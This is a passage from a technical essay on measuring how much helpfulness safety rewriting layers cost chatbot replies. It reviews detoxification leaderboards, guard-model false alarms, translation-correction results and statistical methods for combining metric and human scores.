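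Protasov and colleagues also tried dropping the similarity score and using xCOMET-lite for both meaning and fluency. This version matched human judgments best in four languages, including English, while the version with all three parts did best in the other five. xCOMET-lite is useful for evaluating detoxification, but these results don't measure how well it would detect one missing warning in a long reply.

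### Two leaderboards for 2025

Instead of a human ranking, the 2025 organisers published a second leaderboard based on an LLM judge. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on earlier human judgments of meaning and toxicity, and it agreed with people better than larger general models did in most languages. These are the average joint scores for the nine languages with training data:

| Rewriter | Automatic metrics | LLM judge |
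|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| MetaDetox, a team using DeepSeek | 0.685 | 0.812 |
| mT0, fine-tuned for detoxification | 0.675 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| Deletion of listed toxic words | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 | 0.432 |

An unchanged copy of the original text removes nothing, yet it scored more than half as high as the best systems on both leaderboards. On the automatic metrics for Amharic, it scored 0.461, higher than both GPT-4 (0.412) and the team with the best average across the nine languages (0.446). The toxicity rule gives a zero only if the rewrite is more toxic than the original, so a copy avoids the penalty. It also scores very high on similarity.

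The automatic metrics also exaggerate how much better human rewrites are than system rewrites. When scoring the human reference, they compare it with itself, so one of the two terms in the similarity formula is always 1. With the weights above, a system rewrite that has a cosine of 0.85 with both the original and the reference scores 0.85. A human reference equally close to the original scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.94. In the version that Protasov and colleagues describe, the human reference also always gets full marks for toxicity, because a rewrite only has to be at least as neutral as the reference.

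*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites the 2025 task as evidence that automatic detoxification is still far from the human standard, especially in languages with little training data. The LLM judge's scores support this for some of those languages. In Tatar, the human references scored 0.724 and the best system 0.611. But in English, the best systems scored 0.893 and the human references 0.846.

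The comparison between the human references and the best system is unsettled. In Hebrew, the automatic metrics scored the references higher, 0.772 to 0.531, while the LLM judge scored them lower, 0.528 to 0.681. The judge's training and test data included no Hebrew, so we can't tell from the leaderboards which result is closer to what Hebrew speakers would say.

### Aligner and the preference for better answers

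Rewriters for chat models have a broader job than detoxifiers, because a reply's content may itself be harmful. Aligner, a small correcting model that Ji and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. Its 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% across 11 language models.

On those figures, the correction made replies more useful as well as safer. But Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on corrected answers meant to be better in general, so it could add explanations and advice, which makes it a poor test of what a safety rewriter loses. A corrected answer about paracetamol could add a useful paragraph on liver damage and be rated better overall, even if it dropped the exception for people under 50kg. In terms of L, the evaluation measured the overall result without separating missing units from additions.

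RAIL Guard's separate rewriter had the opposite result and made replies less useful. The two results aren't comparable, because the rating methods, original models and questions all differed. But they show that rewriting doesn't have a fixed effect on usefulness, so a team can't use another system's figure for its own rewriting layer.

### Counting the texts made safe

LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues used to rewrite unsafe prompts, edits much more locally. A safety layer could use the same method on model replies. The model gives a text a score, s, that is higher when the text is more likely to be unsafe. To find the words responsible, it hides each word or word fragment, i, in turn and recalculates the score:

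Δᵢ = s − s without i

The model blanks out the parts with the largest Δ, which contribute most to the risk, and fills the gaps with text it predicts is likely in a safe prompt. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, then checks the result, and the process continues until the prompt passes or reaches a limit on the number of edits. Lek and colleagues tested five limits in increasing order and compared this method with methods that need less computation and choose words by the model's attention.

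| How the words were chosen | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, hiding each in turn | 37.6% | 47.9% | 53.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 38.0% | 46.4% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 32.9% | 42.4% | 48.9% | 52.1% |

The percentages are the shares of unsafe prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted after rewriting. The last figure for the best method may be a little too high. It is supposed to be the average over three datasets, but the paper gives their rates as 99.0%, 55.0% and 17.0%, which average 57.0%. The rates vary widely, and on the dataset from OpenAI's moderation research, five out of six prompts were still unsafe at the largest limit.

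Lek and colleagues didn't measure how much of the original meaning the rewrites kept. In one of their examples, a request for the best ways to "cause the end of the world" became one for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". Only three of the 11 words changed, but the new prompt asks for something else. It counts as a success because it is safe. The original request may have contained nothing worth keeping, but a safe rewrite that replaced the useful half of a partly harmful request would also count as a success.

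Qwen3Guard's verdict determines both when the rewriting stops and whether it counts as a success. Every extra attempt adds another chance that the guard will wrongly accept an unsafe prompt, much as a larger pool of candidates exposes more of a metric's errors. A different guard, or a person, should check the final versions. Lek and colleagues describe the rewriting as a proof of concept, and a fuller test could report the share of kept units beside the success rate at each limit. Raising the limit from the smallest to the next made another 10.3% of prompts safe, while raising it from the fourth to the fifth added only 3.6%. If each increase loses a similar amount of meaning, the last ones may not be worthwhile.

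### Replies flagged because of the question

Some loss starts before the rewrite, when the checker flags a reply that was already safe. Lek and colleagues tested guard models for this error with 250 safe replies. They paired each reply with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the models to judge only the reply, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies rated unsafe rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. It didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and replies.

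This matters for rewriting because the safe reply to a dangerous question is often a careful one, such as a refusal with a helpline number or general safety information. A checker influenced by the question would send that reply to the rewriter, and any detail dropped there would be unintended loss.

A low false-alarm rate isn't enough reason to choose a checker, because the checker may also miss unsafe texts. The largest ShieldGemma model correctly accepted 98.0% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, compared with 87.9% for LLaDA-Guard, but partly because it flagged few texts of any kind. Across six datasets of safe and unsafe texts, its average F1 for detecting unsafe ones was 35.7%, compared with 84.9% for LLaDA-Guard.

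### Benchmarks before and after a safety layer

Developers often estimate how much a defence degrades a model by running the same benchmark with and without it. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for SafeCoDe, a defence for models that take images as well as text. SafeCoDe acts while the model is writing its reply, rather than rewriting a finished one. It scores possible next words with the real image and again with a noisy copy, then subtracts a multiple of the noisy-image scores from the real-image scores, which emphasises words that depend on the picture. Another model judges whether the request is safe in context, and SafeCoDe raises or lowers the probability of refusal phrases accordingly over the first few words.

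Comparing real and noisy images helped on its own. In Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 5.0% to 3.8%. Correct responses to unsafe requests rose from 7.3% to 9.5% in ordinary chat, and from 14.5% to 29.1% when the model acted as an assistant in a physical setting. Liu and colleagues found that another defence, AdaShield-Adapt, often handled unsafe requests better than the undefended model but refused many more harmless ones.

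Refusal rates don't measure partial losses. If a defence turned the paracetamol reply into "Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol", the refusal rate would stay the same, because the model would still have given an answer.

General benchmarks can miss damage that is concentrated in a few kinds of reply. Liu and colleagues also tested SafeCoDe on four sets of ordinary tasks, including mathematics problems with pictures, and report that it preserved the model's usefulness. That is a fair test for a method that acts on every reply, but a rewriting layer changes only the replies its checker flags, and few mathematics answers look dangerous. If the checker flagged 1% of the benchmark answers and the rewriter ruined all of them, the score would fall by at most one percentage point, even though the same layer might ruin a large share of the answers about medicines.

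### Safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI avoided the need for rewriting by training GPT-5 to produce safe completions, which are answers that help as much as the safety policy allows. For a question with both harmless and harmful uses, the model might give general information without the operational details, where an earlier model would have either answered fully or refused. OpenAI found that this training made the model safer on such questions and also more helpful.

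During training, each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. This has the same form as J, so the reward alone doesn't show which score was low. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, as does one with the scores reversed.

Safe completions have an advantage over rewriting because the model plans the whole answer around what it may say, instead of repairing a text after something has been removed, such as the paracetamol reply without its dose. But the loss is harder to measure because there is no original reply whose units an evaluator can mark and look for in the final version. The closest substitute is to ask a differently trained model the same question, but any difference between the two answers could come from something other than the safety training.

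### WMT's correction task

Repairing a text without changing more than necessary is also a problem in translation. WMT25 had a task for it, with 6,000 machine translations in six language pairs. Teams received each translation with its source, a quality score and marked errors, and had to correct it with as few changes as possible. Lavie and colleagues measured the improvement with CometKiwi:

ΔCOMET = score of corrected translation − score of original translation

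They then divided this by the translation edit rate, or TER, which is the number of inserted, deleted, replaced and moved words divided by the length of the text:

gain-to-edit ratio = ΔCOMET / TER

A high ratio means a large improvement from few changes. The table shows averages over the six language pairs. The edits per word are estimated by dividing each language pair's gain by its ratio.

| Entry | Method | ΔCOMET | Gain-to-edit ratio | Edits per word |
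|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslate with a model chosen by quality score | +0.020 | 0.016 | 1.3 |
| Phrase-S1 | Improve fluency, with reasoning | +0.003 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 | −0.033 | 0.3 |
| Phrase-S3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 | 0.3 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 | 0.4 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Blank out marked errors and refill them | −0.011 | −0.007 | 1.5 |

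Four of the six entries made the translations worse on average, according to CometKiwi. The winner improved them but replaced nearly everything, which was not the purpose of the task. SurreyPAI-S2 was designed to change only the marked errors, yet it made more edits than there were words. Developers of span editors should check how much their systems change in practice.

These results are uncertain because no human judged the corrections, and CometKiwi was one of the weaker metrics at WMT25. Lavie and colleagues estimate in the same paper that two translation systems must differ by 0.048 on CometKiwi before there is an 80% chance that human judges would find a significant difference. The winner's gain was less than half of that. Scores from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference, also favoured SurreyPAI-S1 but fell after correction for the other five entries.

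The entries did best in Icelandic, where five of the six improved the translations. Lavie and colleagues explain that correction helps more when the original is weak, and that most of the translations in the test were already good. This is a problem for safety rewriting because a flagged reply is usually well written, with one problem or, if the checker was wrong, none. The rewriter therefore has many more ways to damage the reply than to improve it.

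### A gain-to-edit ratio for safety

The most direct safety version of the ratio would replace ΔCOMET with the share of barred units that the rewriter removed, and divide that by edits per word. The paracetamol reply shows a serious flaw in this ratio. The policy bars dose figures, so the original 28-word reply contains one unit to remove and two to keep. All four rewrites below remove the barred unit. R is the number of barred units removed, and L is the unintended loss.

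| Rewrite | Edits | Safety gain per edit rate | L | R / (R + L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight" becomes "the recommended number of" | 4 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, but "under 50kg" also becomes "over 50kg" | 5 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The dose sentence is gone, and "less" becomes "a lower dose than usual" | 17 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Follow the recommended dose of paracetamol." | 27 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.33 |

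The direct version scores the second rewrite much better than the third, although the second gives dangerous advice and the third is fine. It penalises the third for deleting a whole sentence, as the policy required, and for rewording the next one so that it still made sense.

The original ratio is also misleading when corrections lower quality. SurreyPAI-S2 lowered quality the most but had a better ratio than Pacifico, because it made more edits and so had a smaller loss per edit.

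The last column avoids both problems by counting damage instead of edits:

gain-to-loss ratio = R / (R + L)

The measure is 1 if the rewriter removed barred content and lost nothing else, and 0 if it lost other content without removing any barred content. Harmless rewording doesn't affect it. A team that weights errors by severity can use the weighted loss in place of L, so a missing warning counts for more than a missing aside.

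The ratio is undefined for a single reply that needed no change and received none, so a team should add up R and L over all the rewritten replies before dividing. The ratio then also includes false alarms. If a layer correctly removes 20 barred units but loses 40 harmless ones, mostly from replies that never needed rewriting, its ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. The ratio doesn't penalise barred units left in the text, so the team must also report the share that the layer removed. Otherwise, a rewriter that fixed one easy reply and left the rest alone would get a perfect score.

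Counting edits is still useful as a warning, because a program can do it for every reply without anyone marking units. If a layer that normally changes 10% of the words starts changing 60%, someone should read a sample of its rewrites.

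## How to estimate the helpfulness cost of a rewriting layer

The gain-to-loss ratio compares rewriters on the replies they change. The total helpfulness users lose also depends on how often the layer changes a reply, so a company can't estimate it from the ratio alone. For example, a rewriter that ruins every reply it changes does little damage overall if it changes only one in a million.

### The cost formula

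The helpfulness cost is the average loss of usefulness over all replies, including those the layer leaves alone. Unchanged replies lose nothing, so

helpfulness cost = share of replies the layer rewrites × mean loss per rewrite

Suppose a layer rewrites 2% of replies, and rewriting lowers their helpfulness scores by an average of 12 points out of 100. The average loss across all replies is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points.

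A team can measure the points lost on the scale for kept content, where the loss is 100 minus the rewrite's score. It can also use helpfulness ratings, but then people have to rate the original too, since it may not have been very helpful. The two results can differ a lot because helpfulness ratings that ignore the policy also count intended removals as losses, so the team should say which scale it used.

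It should also report how often a user gets a rewrite with a serious error:

serious errors per reply = share of replies the layer rewrites × share of rewrites with a serious error

If the layer rewrites 2% of replies and one rewrite in ten has a serious error, then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of all replies, or 2 in 1,000, have a serious error. A service that sends a million replies a day would send 2,000 with serious errors. The team has to define "serious" before judging begins, for example by counting only the losses that judges mark as critical.

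The share of replies rewritten is easy to measure from the layer's logs, so human effort should go into judging the rewrites. It's much better to sample rewrites directly, because a random sample of 200 replies from all traffic would include only about four rewrites. This requires the layer to store each original reply, since asking the model the same question again may produce a different one.

### What the average hides

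These three layers have the same helpfulness cost:

| Layer | Share rewritten | Loss per rewrite | Cost | Losses of 50 points or more, per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12 points every time | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 5 points in nine out of ten, 75 in the tenth | 0.24 | 2 |
| C | 24% | 1 point every time | 0.24 | 0 |

Few users of layer C would notice a difference. Layer B is usually less harmful than layer A, but it occasionally damages a reply the way the one-line rewrite damaged the paracetamol answer. Most people would probably consider B the worst of the three, but the helpfulness cost alone does not justify that ranking.

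Gains can also hide losses, as they may have done in Aligner's evaluation. If half of a layer's rewrites raised helpfulness by 10 points and the other half lowered it by 10, the average change would be zero, but users whose answers lost a warning wouldn't benefit from the better advice other users received. The team should therefore report gains and losses separately.

### Sampling the traffic the layer will meet

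Both parts of the formula depend on what people ask. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are about medicine. The layer rewrites 11% of these, with a mean loss of 21 points, and 1% of all other replies, with a mean loss of 1 point. Overall it rewrites 2% of replies with a mean loss of 12 points, as before. But the average medical reply loses 0.11 × 21 = 2.31 points and the average reply on other subjects loses 0.01, so the cost changes with the mix:

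| Share of replies about medicine | Helpfulness cost |
|---|---|
| 2%, as in a general set of test questions | 0.06 |
| 10%, as in the chatbot's real traffic | 0.24 |
| 50%, as in a health company's chatbot | 1.16 |

A team that used the general test questions would report a quarter of the true loss in helpfulness. A health company that relied on the chatbot maker's figure of 0.24 would be off by a factor of nearly five. Prompts written to attack the model are also a poor sample, because they contain few of the innocent questions that a checker flags by mistake.

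The simplest approach is to draw rewrites at random from recent logs, over a period long enough to include weekends and other regular changes in use. If privacy rules prevent this, the team can use test questions to estimate the loss for each subject, then weight the results by each subject's share of real traffic. The weighting corrects the mix of subjects, but not differences between test questions and real ones within a subject. For example, the test questions may be clearer than the ones people ask.

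### When a difference in scores means something

The drop in a metric's score from original to rewrite is not a substitute for human judgments of the loss, though it is cheaper to measure. A six-point drop in the score doesn't mean that usefulness fell by six points, and a person may not notice any difference.

Lavie and colleagues studied how large a gap between two translation systems has to be to be meaningful. They repeatedly resampled the texts and recalculated the metric's scores to see whether the gap could be due to the choice of texts. They also ran a t-test on the human scores for the same two systems. For each metric, they then fitted curves showing how the chance of a significant result rises with the size of the gap. The table gives the gaps at which that chance reached 80% for the 14 language pairs with references.

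| Metric | Gap needed for the metric's own test | Gap needed for the human test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10 |

A gap of 2 BLEU would usually be statistically significant in a test on BLEU scores, but the chance that human judges also found a significant difference would be less than 80%. Many researchers treat a gap of 0.5 BLEU as meaningful, which is too low a threshold even for the test on BLEU scores.

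The two columns differ because the metric's own significance test accounts only for chance in which texts were chosen. Scoring more texts reduces that uncertainty but doesn't correct a metric that consistently overrates one system. With enough texts, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, even one caused entirely by the metric's bias.

These thresholds don't transfer to safety rewrites, because they apply to translation systems and depend on how many texts people judged. Lavie and colleagues also warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation. For safety rewrites too, though, a gap probably has to be several times larger than the metric's own test suggests.

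LLM judges have the same problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. By many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly, because when a judge makes little random error, even a slight, consistent bias can look significant. In one demonstration, a real judge whose agreement with people counted as "substantial" would have led a researcher to publish a false result.

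### Correcting a metric with a few human scores

A team can combine a small human sample with a large automatic one, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) do in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using a method called prediction-powered evaluation. A metric scores many texts, people score a few of the same kind, and the team uses the human scores to correct the metric's average.

Gao and colleagues use the method to compare two translation systems on the same source texts. For a rewriting layer, the original reply takes the place of one system's output and the rewrite takes the place of the other's. Each pair then has two measures of loss:

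d = human score of the original − human score of the rewrite

m = metric score of the original − metric score of the rewrite

People judge n pairs, which gives both d and m. Another N pairs have only m. The estimated mean loss is

estimate = λ × (mean of m over the N unjudged pairs) + (mean of d − λm over the n judged pairs)

The first part is the metric's result on the large sample. The second corrects for the metric's error, which is measured on the pairs that people also scored. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the average human score. The metric and the judges can use different scales, because λ also converts between them.

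To see why the estimate is unbiased, suppose both groups are random samples of the same rewrites. The metric's expected loss, μₘ, is then the same in both. If the true mean of the human losses is μ_d, the expected value of the estimate for any fixed λ is

λμₘ + (μ_d − λμₘ) = μ_d

The metric's bias, however large, cancels out because its average error is the same in both groups, so even a similarity score that counts every intended removal as a loss is usable.

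Rearranging the formula shows what the metric adds:

estimate = mean of d + λ × (mean of m, unjudged − mean of m, judged)

Suppose people find a mean loss of 12 points in the judged pairs. The metric gives a mean loss of 9 for those pairs and 10 for the unjudged ones, and λ is 1. The judged rewrites seem to have been slightly milder than usual, so the estimate rises to 12 + (10 − 9) = 13.

### Why the saving is the squared correlation

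A good estimate should also vary little from sample to sample. If σ_d and σₘ are the standard deviations of d and m, and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

variance = [σ_d² − 2λρσ_dσₘ + λ²σₘ²(1 + n/N)] / n

The middle term lowers the variance when the metric tracks the human losses, and the last term raises it because the metric adds noise of its own. The best balance is at

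λ = ρσ_d / [σₘ(1 + n/N)]

When N is much larger than n, we can ignore n/N. Putting this λ into the variance then gives

variance = σ_d²(1 − ρ²) / n

With human scores alone, the variance is σ_d²/n. To match the variance of the combined estimate, people would have to judge n/(1 − ρ²) pairs instead of n. The metric therefore reduces the number of pairs people have to judge by a fraction ρ².

Suppose people judge 200 pairs and the losses have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

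- 20/√200 = 1.41 points from the human scores alone
- 1.41 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 1.22 points with a metric correlated at 0.5 and a very large unjudged sample

Without the metric, people would have to judge 267 pairs to reach a standard error of 1.22, so the metric saves a quarter of the judging. The unjudged sample needs to be large, because the standard error would rise to 1.26 with 800 unjudged pairs and to 1.32 with 200.

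The correlation has to be between the differences, d and m. A metric that scores good replies high and bad ones low may still be poor at measuring how much a particular reply lost. Gao and colleagues found that translation metrics usually correlated less with the difference between two systems' scores than with either system's scores. For Czech–Ukrainian in 2024, the average correlation was 0.25 for the differences and 0.43 for the individual systems' scores.

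A useless metric does little harm because its correlation, and therefore its λ, is near zero. Even a metric that tends to score worse texts higher can help, because its λ is negative.

### How much judging real metrics save

Gao and colleagues tested the method by treating six sets of WMT human scores as if they were the whole population. For each sample size, they made 1,000 random draws of 20 to 200 human-judged segments and 800 segments without human judgments, then compared the estimates with the full data. The LLM judge GEMBA alone gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with the human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

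They call the average squared correlation over all pairs of systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It estimates the share of judging that a metric saves. The best metric in each dataset saved much less than the 25% in the example:

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
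| Chinese–English 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

How much judging a metric saves depends on how well it scores single texts, and a good record at ranking systems helps little. On Japanese–English, CometKiwi-XXL's average scores for whole systems correlated with the human averages at 0.987, yet it saved only a tenth of the judging.

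These results are modest but unsurprising. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had applied a similar method to summaries and answers to questions. It cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, partly because noisy human ratings limit the saving even with a perfect metric.

A 10% saving means judging 180 pairs instead of 200, which saves about two hours out of 21 at 6.3 minutes a pair. If the team judges all 200 anyway, the margin of error shrinks by about 5%. Either benefit is worth having if the metric is already running, but is too small to justify building one. The team should budget for human judging as if there were no metric.

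Arawjo is stricter, suggesting that a judge needs a squared correlation of at least 0.4 to be worthwhile and is too poor to use below 0.2. None of the best metrics in the table reaches 0.4. Arawjo was mainly concerned with small evaluations, where the error from estimating λ can cancel out a small gain. With a few hundred judged pairs, a 10% saving is probably real but easy to do without.

The saving could be larger for safety rewrites, because some lose all of the original meaning and others lose none, and a metric may detect that difference more easily than the difference between two good translations. It could be smaller if the metric scores intended removal and unintended loss the same way, because it would then correlate poorly with judges who distinguish them. The team can estimate the saving from its own judged pairs, but 200 pairs give only a rough figure. If the measured correlation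 is 0.32, which implies a 10% saving, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%.

Pairing each rewrite with its own original may save more human judgments than the metric does. Rating a random set of originals and the rewrites of a different set mixes differences between questions into the result. When Gao and colleagues compared these two designs using human scores alone, separate texts raised the variance by an average of 18% for Japanese–English and 128% for English–German. An 18% increase is equivalent to losing about 15% of the judgments.

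### How many pairs to judge

The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% margin of error of e points,

n = (1.96 × σ_d / e)² × (1 − ρ²)

With a standard deviation of 20 and a large unjudged sample, this gives:

| Margin of error | Humans alone | Metric saving 10% | Metric saving 25% | Metric saving 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 97 | 87 | 73 | 49 |
| ±2 points | 385 | 346 | 289 | 193 |
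| ±1 point | 1,537 | 1,383 | 1,153 | 769 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and no metric in the WMT data comes close to offsetting that increase. The margin for the helpfulness cost is much smaller, because it is the margin per rewrite multiplied by the share of replies rewritten. If the layer rewrites 2% of replies, a margin of ±2 points per rewrite becomes ±0.04 points per reply. A team that only needs to know whether the helpfulness cost is closer to 0.2 or 2 points per reply can therefore judge fairly few pairs.

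Choosing between two rewriters takes more work because the difference between them is usually smaller than the loss itself. If both rewrite the same replies, the original's score cancels out, and d becomes the difference between the two rewrites' scores. If the standard deviation of d is also 20 points, people would need to judge about 126 replies to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the true difference is 5 points, and 349 when it is 3 points. A true difference of 1 point would require 3,140 replies, which is rarely worth the effort.

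Very small samples can also produce too many false positives. In simulations with 20 judged pairs and no real difference, the standard version of the prediction-powered test that Gao and colleagues studied reported a difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%, mainly because 20 pairs are too few to estimate the variances and the correlation reliably. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each pair's differences and recalculates the estimate many times, stayed close to 5%.

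That test assumes that losses are spread evenly around their mean. This is reasonable when comparing two similar rewriters, but it is a poor assumption when measuring the loss from original to rewrite, where most rewrites may lose little and a few lose nearly everything. A larger sample is safer there. Arawjo sets an absolute minimum of 15 human scores, but that is far too few for losses as uneven as layer B's.

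Using the same judged pairs to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error can also make the margin slightly too narrow. A team that evaluates its layer every month can avoid this by using last month's λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so an outdated value only reduces the saving.

### Estimating the rate of serious errors

A sample large enough to estimate the mean loss may be too small to estimate the rate of serious errors precisely. If 20 of 200 rewrites contain a serious error, the rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. If the layer rewrites 2% of all replies, this means between 1.3 and 3 serious errors per 1,000 replies, which is still accurate enough for most decisions.

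Rarer errors are harder to measure. If one rewrite in 500 could put someone in hospital, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. Finding none is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. A service that rewrites 20,000 replies a day could therefore produce up to about 300 dangerous rewrites a day, even if its evaluation found none and met its target for the mean loss.

An automatic checker can help people choose which rewrites to check. In the earlier example, a program flagged 135 of 1,000 rewrites, including 40 of the 50 damaged ones. Suppose people check all 135, then a random 100 of the other 865, and find one more damaged rewrite in that sample. Each of the 100 represents 8.65 unflagged rewrites, so the estimated total is 40 + 8.65, or about 49 damaged rewrites. The standard error is about 9, compared with 12 if people had checked 235 rewrites chosen at random.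 Without the weighting, the damage rate would appear to be 41 out of 235, or 17%, instead of 5%.

Another approach is to correct the program's count for its known error rates. If the program flags a share t of damaged rewrites and a share f of intact ones, then

damage rate = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

Here t is 40/50 = 0.8, f is 95/950 = 0.1 and the share flagged is 0.135, so the estimate is 0.035/0.7 = 5%. When damage is rare, this method needs a very accurate value of f. If the team had measured f as 0.12 instead of 0.10, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.2%.

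*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also estimates failure rates from a judge's rates of correct and false alarms. Its main method adds limits on how bad the judge can plausibly be, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate more stable. The gain was largest when human labels were scarce, so the method looks useful for a team with few labels. However, the limits can't reveal kinds of error that are missing from the labelled sample.

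### When the estimate goes wrong

The correction works only if the judged pairs are a random sample of the rewrites. Teams have good reasons to choose pairs in other ways, such as judging the rewrites that changed most. Similarly, WMT25 made the most of its judges' time by collecting human scores only for the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. That is sensible for comparing systems, but it would distort an estimate of average loss.

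Suppose half of all rewrites change a lot and half change little, and λ is 1.

| Rewrites | Mean human loss | Mean metric loss | Metric's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily changed | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Lightly changed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With a random sample, the estimate is 7 + 5 = 12, which is correct. If people judge only the heavily changed rewrites, it becomes 7 + 8 = 15. Using the metric brings the estimate closer than the human average alone, which would have been 20, but it is still wrong, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect the error. The same problem occurs if the judged pairs are from last spring and the unjudged ones are from this week, or if judges may skip difficult replies.

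Biased human ratings are a more serious problem because the method treats those ratings as the truth. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that, on average, it matches the result these judges would give if they scored every rewrite. WMT's English–Russian judges found about a fifth of the errors that unhurried linguists marked. If a safety team's judges miss losses at a similar rate, the corrected estimate will leave out those losses too. Judging more pairs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this bias.

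A team can also use the same formula with ordinary readers' scores in place of m. The readers score a large random sample of pairs, and experts score a small random part of it. The readers' average errors cancel out just as a metric's do, and the gain in precision should be larger if the readers follow the experts more closely than a metric does. For medical rewrites, a pharmacist might score 100 of the 1,000 pairs that ordinary readers score. If the readers' loss scores correlate with the pharmacist's at 0.7, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 180 pairs scored by the pharmacist alone.
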